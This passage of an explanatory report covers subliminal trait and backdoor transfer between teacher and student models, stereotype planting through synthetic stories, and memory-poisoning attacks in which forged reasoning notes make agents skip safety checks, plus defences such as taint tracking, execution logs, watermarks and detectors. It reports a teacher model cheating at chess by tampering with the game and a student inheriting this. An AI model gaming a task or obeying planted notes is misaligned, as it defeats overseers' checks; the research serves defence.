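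Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the peak at intermediate ranks to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 examples, both LoRA and fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference strongly. More passes over a small dataset did not have the same effect as more examples.

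Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also observed subliminal learning under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect, but it makes a large difference on small datasets. A company with about 11,000 examples, as at Purdue, would probably face more risk from LoRA than from full fine-tuning. The 87% is close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues reported each student's result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference.

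It is less clear whether keeping the student close to the original model helps. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on large weight changes strengthened the effect in high-rank adapters. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty on departing from the original model's behaviour, strong early in training and weaker later, substantially reduced it. The penalties differ in form and timing, so both findings may hold, but a company can't assume that any given penalty will help. The same study found that the student's preferences can rise and fall during training and can shift even when the teacher has none. A test therefore needs several checkpoints and a comparison student trained on a neutral teacher's data.

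### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted how often a student had a higher probability of naming the target animal than every comparison student, and measured the gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain in those cases (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
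| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without them. The models tested were small and had no chat training, and transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

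*Phantom Transfer* found that preferences could pass between model families through a teacher model's answers to ordinary questions. Feng and colleagues cite later work showing that those answers still contain subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models can often spot. If so, a better reviewer, whether a person or a model, might catch much of the transfer between families but would help less with transfer between copies of the same model.

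A statistical test may sometimes detect a trait that a reader would miss. Tang and colleagues replaced each teacher's number sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies. The random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. For Pythia, comparing a teacher's number frequencies with a neutral teacher's could therefore in principle reveal the trait. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so in those models the signal probably depends on which numbers appear together and in what order.

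### Skills, backdoors and social bias

Dubiński and colleagues tested traits closer to the ones that worry safety researchers. They trained one teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a version that adjusted only the models' attention layers. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on number sequences the teacher generated, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. A third teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

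In the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain more information than the text alone. A fine-tuning corpus normally holds only text, as in the letter-counting experiment, so that result is the most relevant of the three to the support company. The researchers also transferred the French backdoor through text alone, but with a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million number sequences.

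Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tried to plant specific social prejudices through stories and code. They weakened a teacher model's safety training by fine-tuning it on about 6,000 examples of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then gave the teacher a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact, such as that men are naturally better leaders, and had it write stories, programs and solutions to maths problems. A keyword filter and a judge model removed anything that referred to the stereotyped group.

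They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark that includes questions without enough information to answer, such as who probably committed a crime. The right answer is "unknown". The score is

$$\beta \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times 100,$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the model leans towards stereotyped answers. The table shows the average increase over four stereotypes.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
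| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | +25.2 | +19.5 | +16.4 |
| Code | +15.8 | +2.5 | +5.5 |

These averages overstate what a typical training run would produce, because most of them use the highest value reached at any point in training. Still, the bias also appeared in open-ended answers. For the stereotype that poor people are lazy, the share of Llama's answers that a judge model rated as biased rose by 61.6 percentage points. Maths solutions passed on almost no bias, perhaps because there is little freedom in how to write them.

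The attack needed both a weakened teacher and a biased prompt. In a comparison using stories and Llama, the full attack raised the score by 21.6 points. The weakened teacher without the prompt raised it by 4.7, and stories by an ordinary teacher lowered it by 3.4. The effect also depended on which model family the data came from. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points with data from its own family and by 6.6 with data from Llama. OLMo's score rose by 13.5 points with data from its own family and fell by 2.7 with data from Llama.

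### Testing for a suspected trait

Cho and colleagues also built a detector. If a teacher wrote a dataset under a biased prompt $s$, the examples should become more probable when a model sees that prompt. For a request $p_i$ and response $r_i$, they compute

$$w_i = \log p_\theta(r_i \mid p_i, s) - \log p_\theta(r_i \mid p_i)$$

and average the result over the dataset. They repeat this with 20 neutral sentences of the same form, for example about volcanoes instead of a religious group. The detector flags the dataset if the suspected prompt's average is more than three standard deviations above the neutral ones.

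The detector flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. Detection varied by subject, from all six datasets about religion to one of six about gender. With only 12 neutral datasets, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 22%. Users also have to specify which bias to test for. The detector could confirm a suspicion that the support assistant treats one group of customers worse, but it wouldn't identify which group to check.

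### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, regardless of the example's content. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods based on gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If a list of numbers and the answer "dog" have similar gradients, training on the numbers should also make "dog" more likely.

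The simplest method, GradCos, measures the cosine similarity between the two gradients. A variant subtracts the average similarity for 16 other animals. The most elaborate, EK-FAC, approximates an influence function:

$$\text{influence}(z) = \nabla L(z)^{\mathsf T} H^{-1} \nabla L(q).$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $q$ is the question with the unwanted answer, and $H$ measures how the gradient changes as the weights change. For large models, $H$ is far too big to compute exactly.

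The researchers ranked the training data with each method, trained students on different parts of the ranking and compared the results. They used three models and three animals for each. EK-FAC worked well for Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, where the top 30% of examples produced the full effect, but it separated the data much less clearly for the same model and elephants. On OLMo-3-7B, no method reliably ranked whole examples for any animal except dogs. The two GradCos methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

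Scoring individual tokens worked better than scoring whole examples, probably because only a few tokens in each example carry the signal and averaging dilutes it. Even then, EK-FAC mostly did worse than selecting divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. A defender needs several copies of the teacher with different traits to find these tokens, and a company that bought its data won't have those copies.

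Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one setting and failed in another, so a company would have to validate a method on its own model and trait before deleting anything. Like the detector for social bias, attribution can only check for a trait that someone already suspects, because it requires a question that brings out the unwanted behaviour.

### Discovering a trait without naming it

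Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, a method that doesn't require suspecting a particular trait beforehand. It relies on the idea that a teacher model passes on its trait to a similar degree in everything it writes, while the skills a student model learns vary from task to task.

The method collects $m$ datasets on different tasks from the same teacher, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each, and records the weight changes $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m$. It then computes their average and their scatter:

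$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The estimated trait direction is $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, scaled to length 1. When the trait and the skills vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose a skill contributes 10 units on average with a variance of 25, and the trait contributes 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.01. The skill dominates the plain average, but the division gives the skill a weight of 0.4 and the trait a weight of 100.

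A tester can find out what the direction represents by shifting a model's weights far along it and reading the model's answers. In the experiments, models shifted this way began to mention the teacher's favourite animal when asked unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the direction from a student's weight change suppressed the preference for that animal with little effect on task performance.

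Egan and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks: number sequences, code, two kinds of written-out reasoning, news summaries, and sequences of colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Every test used animal preferences from a system prompt, one model (Qwen2.5-7B) and LoRA at rank 8. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the altered model's answers.

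The method can miss a trait that the teacher passes on unevenly. Egan and colleagues argue that such a trait is less dangerous because students won't inherit it reliably. This argument is less convincing for backdoors, which are meant to appear only in certain conditions and which they leave to future work. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, social biases passed strongly through stories, less through code and hardly at all through maths. A dataset containing all three could violate the method's main assumption even though the bias is harmful.

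### When to examine the teacher

Reading the generated text makes sense when the harm has to appear there. For example, a student can't learn a false password address from examples that never contain it. For a general preference or tendency, it makes more sense to test the teacher, especially if the student has the same base model. A teacher with a preference for cats will usually name them when asked for its favourite animal, but a reader can't detect that preference in the number sequences it generates. One set of tests also covers everything the teacher writes under the same conditions.

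Those conditions include the system prompt. In the paraphrase experiment, the teacher was the ordinary model with a system prompt, so testing it without the prompt would have found nothing wrong. Suppose the support company's sales team once told the assistant to favour the premium plan, and the assistant wrote thousands of ticket summaries under that instruction. The company would have to test the assistant with the instruction in place, so it would need a record of which model and prompt produced each summary. Nobody has shown that this preference would pass through support summaries. In tests by Egan and colleagues, news summaries passed on a preference for whales, which appeared in nearly every answer, but did not pass on a preference for giraffes.

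A teacher model's answers only roughly predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues taught teachers a preference using documents written in either the first or the third person. The first-person documents produced a stronger preference in the teacher but a weaker one in the student. A tester can also miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions. For example, the teacher that switched to French would have seemed normal to anyone who tested it only with male names. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call for tests that also monitor a model's internal mechanisms.

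If the company bought the dataset and can't test the teacher, it can do a trial training run. The trial should use the same base model and training settings as the real run, because Feng and colleagues found that the same data can have almost no effect under one configuration and a strong effect under another. Tests of the trained model should include everyday requests as well as direct questions, because many of the student models in that study answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's favourite when asked for something else, such as a short story.

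## What can records of origin show that the text cannot?

A record of origin, or provenance record, shows who or what wrote a text, when, and from which sources. The text itself usually reveals none of this. The support company, for example, needs this record to test the assistant under the conditions that produced a summary. The record also helps the company decide how far to trust a text and what else to check if the text turns out to be wrong, though it can't show that the text is true.

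### What to record

For each memory, *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) records the agent that created it, the protocol it came through, the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of later changes. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also records which earlier entries the model read before writing the new one. Neither design has a separate field for the model version, which the support company would need.

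| Field | What the company can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Writing model and version | Find everything a faulty model wrote |
| Prompt, including standing instructions | Recreate the conditions, or find text written under a biased instruction |
| Source documents | Check a summary against its ticket, or find everything derived from a bad ticket |
| Time | Find what the assistant wrote between an attack and its discovery |
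| Writer identity (assistant, staff member, plugin) | Limit what each writer may add |
| Content hash | Detect later changes and find exact copies |

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if even one character of the text does. It can confirm that a stored ticket is the one the assistant summarised, but it can't restore a deleted ticket, so the company has to keep the tickets too. The hash also won't match reworded copies, which staff can find only through the list of sources.

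Someone who can edit the store may be able to edit the records too. Ouyang and Hou therefore keep a log that only allows additions. When a memory is deleted, the log gains a signed note giving the reason and keeps the original entry's fingerprint.

### Taint tracking

Taint tracking marks data from an untrusted source and passes the mark on to everything derived from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to research on information flow in the 1970s. In the simplest version, a text gets the lowest trust of any of its sources, which is how *APPA* (2026) combines the sources an agent has read. Suppose the assistant summarises one untrusted web page and two trusted reports, then uses the summary and a manual page to write an answer that the system saves:

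```
web page (0.2) ----+
report A (0.9) ----+--> summary (0.2) --+
report B (0.9) ----+                    +--> saved answer (0.2)
manual page (1.0) ----------------------+
```

A summary of reports and a web page can be trusted no more than the web page, because any sentence in it may have come from that page. *SPA* (2026) applies the same rule, so an attacker's email doesn't become trusted text when a model summarises it.

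In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one memory address to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for language models, because they rewrite and summarise what they read. A cautious system can treat everything the model read in a session as a source of what it writes. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), this never sets trust too high, but a single untrusted page lowers trust in everything from that session. Labelling each memory by the passages that support it is more practical, but an attacker can write text that hides which passages those are.

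Ouyang and Hou allow for a similar compromise by estimating how strongly each source $p$ influenced a new entry $c$, as a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1. They measure risk instead of trust, from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside text:

$$\text{risk}(c) = \max_p \; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{risk}(p).$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the weight is above the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the entry takes on the risk of its riskiest influential source. However, the estimated influence may fade over repeated rewriting. In one scenario, the weight is 0.9 at the first rewrite and falls by 30% with each later one. With a threshold of 0.3, the warning remains through the fourth rewrite and disappears at the fifth, after which the system treats the text as trusted.

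By default, the system also trusts an entry with no recorded source. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on such entries, but it also blocks an email that the user directly asked the agent to remember to send.

In a test with three scripted attacks, signatures alone stopped one, while the full system stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also scripted the agent's responses, so this test shows that the rule works as designed but doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the harmful action happened in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with the full system.

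Nearly every summary at the support desk comes from a customer's ticket, so the lowest-trust rule would give almost the whole store low trust. Ouyang and Hou's system still lets the agent read low-trust text and only blocks sensitive actions based on it. Similarly, the support assistant could use summaries for troubleshooting steps but take web addresses only from the manuals.

### Confident wording and trust

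A system could instead estimate trust from the wording, for example by giving "I think" a lower score than "confirmed". Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this and found it easy to exploit. False claims in a confident style received an average trust score of 0.96, while hedged claims received 0.25. Singh wrote both the false claims and the scorer, so the numbers don't show how other systems would do, but any attacker who controls the text can also choose its tone.

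Singh therefore sets trust to the lower of two scores, one for provenance and one for content:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{provenance}}, r_{\text{content}}).$$

Hedged wording can lower trust in a claim, though no amount of confident wording can raise it above the limit for the source. In a simulation, four trusted observations established a fact, and an attacker then repeated a false claim through a source with a provenance score of 0.2. The table shows how often the memory adopted the false claim.

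| How the memory decides | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest claim wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent claim wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust from content alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower of provenance and content | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The memory updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. If only two values are possible, each false claim multiplies the odds of the false value by $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the trust given to the claim. At $r = 0.5$ this factor is 1, so repetition has no effect. At 0.55 it is about 1.22, and 50 repetitions multiply the odds by about 23,000, enough to outweigh four observations with a trust of 0.9. This fits Singh's finding that the defence worked at trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

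At $r = 0.2$ the factor is 0.25, so even a true claim counts as evidence against itself. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with a score of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. This would matter at the support desk, where customers may be the first to notice that a manual is out of date.

The defence also failed completely when the attacker's claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's high score. Keeping the original source's low score brought attack success back to 0%, but doing this in a real system requires taint tracking, which Singh leaves to future work. The provenance scores were assigned in advance, so the study doesn't show how a company should choose them.

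### What a signature proves

Signing makes records harder to forge. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a server uses a secret key to compute a tag from each entry's text, session and time. The system ignores entries without a valid tag, which reduced the success rate of unsigned insertions from 93–100% to 0%. This stops someone who breaks into the database, but not a customer whose false claim the assistant summarises, because the server signs that summary too.

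Sharma's defence against authorised writers retrieves 20 entries and has the model answer five times, each time from five of those entries drawn at random. A judge model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer from the most common class. A single poisoned entry has a 25% chance of being in each draw, so it appears in at least three of the five draws about 10% of the time. The measured attack success rate was 8.0%, but it was 37.8% in a smaller store with 11 entries to draw from. The defence also depends on the judge recognising malicious answers.

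Sharma argues that no filter can guarantee protection by examining content alone, because an attacker can always find fluent false text that passes. The proof assumes such text exists for every filter, which isn't always true. For example, a filter that rejects every web address outside an approved list would stop the lookalike address. The argument is more convincing for claims the company can't check against a list.

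In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) object that a signature proves who wrote an entry, not that the entry is true. If an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, the plugin's false entries will carry valid signatures. Rahman and Kim tested signatures against an attack from *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), which plants false notes in an agent's record of its own reasoning. The notes record a safety check as already completed, so the agent skips it. On all three models tested, the attack succeeded about as often with signatures as with no defence.

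### SENTINEL

Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defence, SENTINEL, with five layers:

1. A keyword filter rejects obvious commands to skip checks.
2. A labelling step assigns a taint value based on the entry's declared source.
3. A threshold removes entries with too much taint.
4. A second screen combines the taint value with a search for suspicious phrases.
5. The Reasoning Guard looks for signs of forged reasoning, such as implausibly perfect results or a reference to more earlier runs than the memory contains.

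SENTINEL reduced attack success from 100% to 0% on a medical-records agent with each of three models. It also reduced attack success from 52% to 6% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% on a shopping agent. It rejected none of 326 harmless entries.

Removing the fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, brought this attack's success rate back to 100%, while removing any other layer changed nothing. The source labels didn't help because the attacker could declare the agent itself as the source. A provenance field is therefore useful only if trusted software fills it in.

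Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that, in a preliminary test, the Reasoning Guard gave little protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the notes. Rahman and Kim's reproduction of SENTINEL likewise stopped almost none of the reworded attacks. It also blocked about a third of the cases in which an agent could legitimately skip a check, because genuine audit notes used the same language as forged ones.

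### Checking claims against an execution log

Rahman and Kim's method ignores the wording and checks what the agent did. Each time a safety check runs, trusted code adds the action and its subject to a separate log. A secret key links each log entry to the one before it, so later changes are detectable. The code lets the agent skip a check only if the log shows that the same check already ran for the same subject.

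The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The last column is the share of legitimate skips that each defence allowed.

| Defence | Reworded attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Detector for unusual entries | 85% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 100% |
| SENTINEL (reproduction) | 99% | 67% |
| Always repeat the check | 0% | 0% |
| Execution log | 0% | 100% |

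With the log in place, none of 300 reworded attacks succeeded on any of the three models. This follows almost directly from the design, since the code blocks every skip without a matching log entry. The log also didn't block any legitimate skips, which is the more useful result. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

The log protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. A false note that leads to some other harmful action would still work. Unless the developers set an expiry date, a check remains valid indefinitely, even if the data changes. The paper's log format has no field for the result, so a failed check would look the same as one that passed. The protection disappears if an attacker obtains the key or can trigger the logged action.

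Many claims in a support store have no matching event in a log. A log can confirm that the assistant ran a network test, but not that a customer's explanation of the fault is correct. It could show that the assistant opened a web address, but not that the address belongs to the company. To check claims like these, the company still needs the manuals or a person who knows the answer.

### Watermarks for text without a record

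Older entries and purchased datasets may have no record of origin. A watermark can provide part of that record if the model that wrote the text added one. In the green-list method, which *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) attributes to Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the model uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens before generating each token, then slightly raises the probability of the green ones.

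*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses typical settings, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and a bonus of 1.5 added to each green token's score. The bonus multiplies a green token's probability relative to a red one's by about 4.5. If green tokens had a total probability of 25% before the bonus, they have 60% after it. If the model was already 99% sure of a red token, their total probability rises only from 1% to about 4%. Predictable text, such as a standard command, is therefore hard to watermark.

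Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a text has $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, and the green share of the vocabulary is $\gamma$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the number expected by chance. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 50 should be green, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If 90 are green, $z$ is 6.5, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. An 80-token summary with the same share of green tokens has a $z$ of 4.1, so shorter texts give weaker evidence.

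Light human editing should leave much of this signal intact. If an editor changes one token in ten and each green list depends on the preceding token, each change affects two positions, so about 80% of the pattern remains and $z$ falls from 6.5 to about 5.2. A paraphrase that leaves only 30% of the pattern lowers $z$ to about 2.0, below the 2.3 needed for a false positive rate of 1%.

Watermark detection rates after paraphrasing vary widely. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that detection of its watermark fell to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another, while the test flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased text without the watermark. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, its detectors caught 97% to 100% of unaltered watermarked text and 82% to 97% after paraphrasing or rewriting. Both results come from the watermarks' own developers. *CORE-BREW* (2026)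 states that an attacker who can rewrite heavily enough will destroy most watermarks based on individual tokens, including its own.

A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another model may have written it or a paraphrase may have removed the mark. A clear watermark shows only that the text came from a model using the watermark's key, so the assistant's false summary about the password page would carry the same watermark as its correct ones.

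### Detectors of AI-written text

Other detectors look for traces that models leave unintentionally. Some measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities that two related models assign to the text. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram are neural networks trained on human-written and model-written examples. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram is trained on human texts paired with closely matching model-written ones.

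These commercial detectors can be very accurate on unedited text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts published before 2022 or on samples from recent models. Their results match less often on real documents. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the two classified 118 of 1,000 news articles differently. Pangram labeled 108 of those 118 as AI-written, while GPTZero labeled them as human-written.

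Rewriting causes much larger problems. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested five detectors on passages from US federal agencies that had been rewritten by a model and then by a "humanizer", a tool that makes AI text look human-written. At a false positive rate of 5%, four detectors caught only 5% to 20% of the humanized versions. The fifth, a general-purpose decision model called Jev, caught 57%. The researchers set the thresholds using the same human passages they tested on, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

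Commercial detectors have the same weakness. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram missed more than 96% of humanized AI rewrites. But when an AI lightly edited human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%.

### When almost everything is AI-written

Like SynthSentry, these detectors reveal little about a store of model-written summaries. Suppose 50 of 10,000 summaries are poisoned, and a detector flags 95% of all the summaries as AI-written. About 48 of the 9,500 flagged summaries are poisoned, so the precision is 0.5%, the same as picking summaries at random.

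The label also covers texts with different origins. A model may have invented an answer, summarised a customer's claim, or corrected the grammar in a staff member's solution. Text that appears human-written isn't necessarily safer, since an attacker can write a false manual page by hand.

The label also doesn't show whether a model changed any facts. Wang and colleagues found that commercial humanizers changed or dropped a number or name in 11% to 58% of documents, depending on the tool. The altered text can still read well, so staff need the original to find the error. If summaries have no record of origin, the company can generate new ones from the original tickets and record their sources. If a ticket no longer exists, the company can mark the summary as being of unknown origin and give it the lowest trust.

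## How are the checks combined in a running pipeline, and what do they cost?

Records of origin can't identify every bad summary, and neither can any of the detectors. A company therefore has to run several checks at different times. At the support desk, a summary might go through these stages:

1. Before storage, fast checks compare the summary with its ticket and search it for commands, passwords and unknown web addresses.
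2. Suspicious summaries go into quarantine, where the retriever can't return them until someone approves them.
3. A periodic scan looks for problems that no single summary reveals, such as groups of near-copies.
4. At retrieval, another check inspects the few summaries that are about to reach the model.
5. After a bad answer, staff trace it to the stored entries that caused it.
6. They remove those entries and everything derived from them, and retrain or replace any model that learned from them.

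A check before storage can prevent all the harm, but the least evidence is available at that point. Once a customer reports a bad answer, staff know which question to investigate, but other customers may have already received the same answer.

### Checks before storage

The system that Chinthala built to write back only checked answers runs three tests on each one. The first measures how well the retrieved documents support the answer. For each sentence $s$ in the answer, a natural language inference model estimates the probability that a retrieved document $x$ supports it. The test takes the best document for each sentence and averages over all the sentences $S$:

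$$\text{grounding} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max_{x} P(x \text{ supports } s).$$

The system rejects the answer if this average is below 0.65. The attribution test calculates the share of the answer's citations that refer to documents the retriever returned. The novelty test rejects an answer whose similarity to any stored document is above 0.90.

These tests let in 140 documents instead of 500, and those 140 doubled the share of questions with a close match in the store, from 20.33% to 40.58%. Most of the gain came from three of the four question sets, where the original store had no close match for any question. On the fourth, a set of programming questions, the share rose only from 81.3% to 84.3%. A support desk with good manuals would probably see a similarly small gain.

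Averaging over sentences can also let an invented sentence through. Suppose a four-sentence summary has three well-supported sentences that score 0.9 each and an invented one that scores 0. The average is 0.675, so the summary passes. Testing each sentence separately would catch the invented one but would also reject more good summaries.

None of the tests can detect a false claim that is already in the source, because the source fully supports a summary that repeats the claim. Chinthala didn't test any attacks.

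On a consumer-grade machine, the average time per question rose from 31.9 seconds with no write-back to 71.0 seconds with the tests. The average was already 54.1 seconds when every answer was saved unchecked, so the tests may account for less than half of the increase. A company can also run the tests after replying to the customer.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a much faster tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The tool sits between an agent and its memory and applies fixed rules to everything the agent reads or writes. The rules check for injected commands, passwords and personal data, changes to protected fields, and entries of unusual size. A policy file determines whether the tool allows the entry, removes part of it, quarantines it or blocks it.

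In the project's own benchmark, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of the 15 harmless entries, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. It missed two access keys slightly longer than its patterns allowed and one large entry just under the size limit.

The result on harmless entries is much weaker evidence than it looks. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the probability of no false alarms in 15 tries is $(1-f)^{15}$. This falls to 5% at

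$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18.$$

The benchmark is therefore compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18%. At that rate, a company that stores 10,000 summaries a day would get about 1,800 false alarms a day. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need to test about 300 harmless entries and get no false alarms. The support company could run this test on summaries that staff have already approved.

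The 40 attacks fell into four categories, none of which covers a plausible false fact: injected commands, changes to protected fields, leaks of sensitive data and unusual size. The tool's creator, Vaishnavi Gudur, told Help Net Security that the rules are only a first layer. Anyone can read them because the code is public, and an attacker can get sensitive data past them by encoding it.

### A review budget

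Suppose the support company stores 10,000 summaries a day and 20 of them are bad. The first check catches 90% of the bad ones and has a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 18 bad summaries and about 200 of the 9,980 clean ones, so its precision is about 8%. At one minute per summary, staff would spend more than three and a half hours a day reading the flagged summaries.

The company then adds a second check, which catches 90% of bad summaries and has a false positive rate of 5%. Staff read only the summaries that both checks flag. If the two checks err independently, about 16 of the 18 bad summaries and 10 of the 200 false alarms remain, so precision rises to about 62% and the reading takes less than half an hour.

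| Which summaries staff read | Bad ones flagged | Clean ones flagged | Precision | Bad ones missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the first check | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |
| Flagged by both, independent errors | 16.2 | 10 | 62% | 3.8 |
| Flagged by both, second check repeats half of the first's false alarms | 16.2 | 100 | 14% | 3.8 |
| Flagged by either, independent errors | 19.8 | 689 | 3% | 0.2 |

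The third row shows how much the result depends on the two checks making independent errors. At a false positive rate of 5%, the second check flags about 499 clean summaries a day, and these could include all 200 that the first check wrongly flagged. The second check would then save staff almost no work, even though its error rates would be exactly those its developers reported.

Two detectors that use the same embeddings are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, one might flag summaries whose embeddings are far from those of approved summaries, while the other is a classifier trained to tell approved embeddings from suspicious ones. If the embedding model places text with a long error code far from ordinary text, both may flag every clean summary that contains such a code.

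They may also miss the same poison, because an attacker who makes a text look ordinary to the embedding model can evade both. This matters most when staff read everything that either check flags. If both checks miss the same two bad summaries, two get through each day instead of the 0.2 in the last row.

The company can measure the overlap by running both checks on several thousand approved summaries. If the second check flags about 5% of the first one's false alarms, their false alarms are close to independent. If it flags half, the third row applies. Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence, for example if one compares embeddings and the other looks up each web address in a list.

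Requiring both checks to flag a summary before blocking it also lets more bad summaries through. The company could reduce the damage by leaving a summary out of the fine-tuning corpus if either check flags it, even if the summary goes into the retrieval store. The company can delete a summary from the store later, but it can't delete what a model has learned from it.

### Quarantine and periodic scans

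A quarantined summary stays on record, but the retriever can't return it. In *memorywire*, a proposed standard format for agent memory (Munirathinam, 2026), entries that need approval stay hidden from retrieval until a reviewer accepts or rejects them. The reviewer sees how each entry would change the existing memory. Reviewing all 10,000 summaries this way would take about 167 hours a day, so the company would have to quarantine only those its checks flag.

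The reviewing tool can also learn which kinds of entry the reviewer always approves and start approving them automatically. This saves time, but an attacker could submit harmless entries of one kind until the tool approves that kind automatically, then submit a harmful one. The tool logs its automatic decisions, so staff can at least check a random sample of them.

Quarantine also delays good summaries. Reviewers might start with summaries that have no close match in the store, because a correct one may be the only answer to the customer's question, and a false one may have no correct summary to compete with it.

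Some problems become visible only after storage, such as a false claim that the assistant repeats in several saved answers. A monthly scan can therefore combine a tool that finds near-copies, such as CleanBase, with shift tests and the fixed questions that measure how varied the answers are.

Checks on text don't help if someone changes the store directly. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* is a ready-made alert rule for stores on Amazon's Bedrock service. Every five minutes, it searches the activity logs for accounts that have changed a store or its data source for the first time within a set period. Under its instructions, staff should check who made the change, whether anyone had requested it and where the new documents came from. If the change was unauthorised, they should suspend the store and restore a known-good version.

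Bedrock's logs leave out direct additions and deletions of documents unless the company turns on extra logging. Without it, the rule misses what Elastic calls the primary way to poison a store. Even with full logging, the rule would not flag a bad summary written by the support assistant, because the assistant's account changes the store every day.

### What the defences cost in ordinary use

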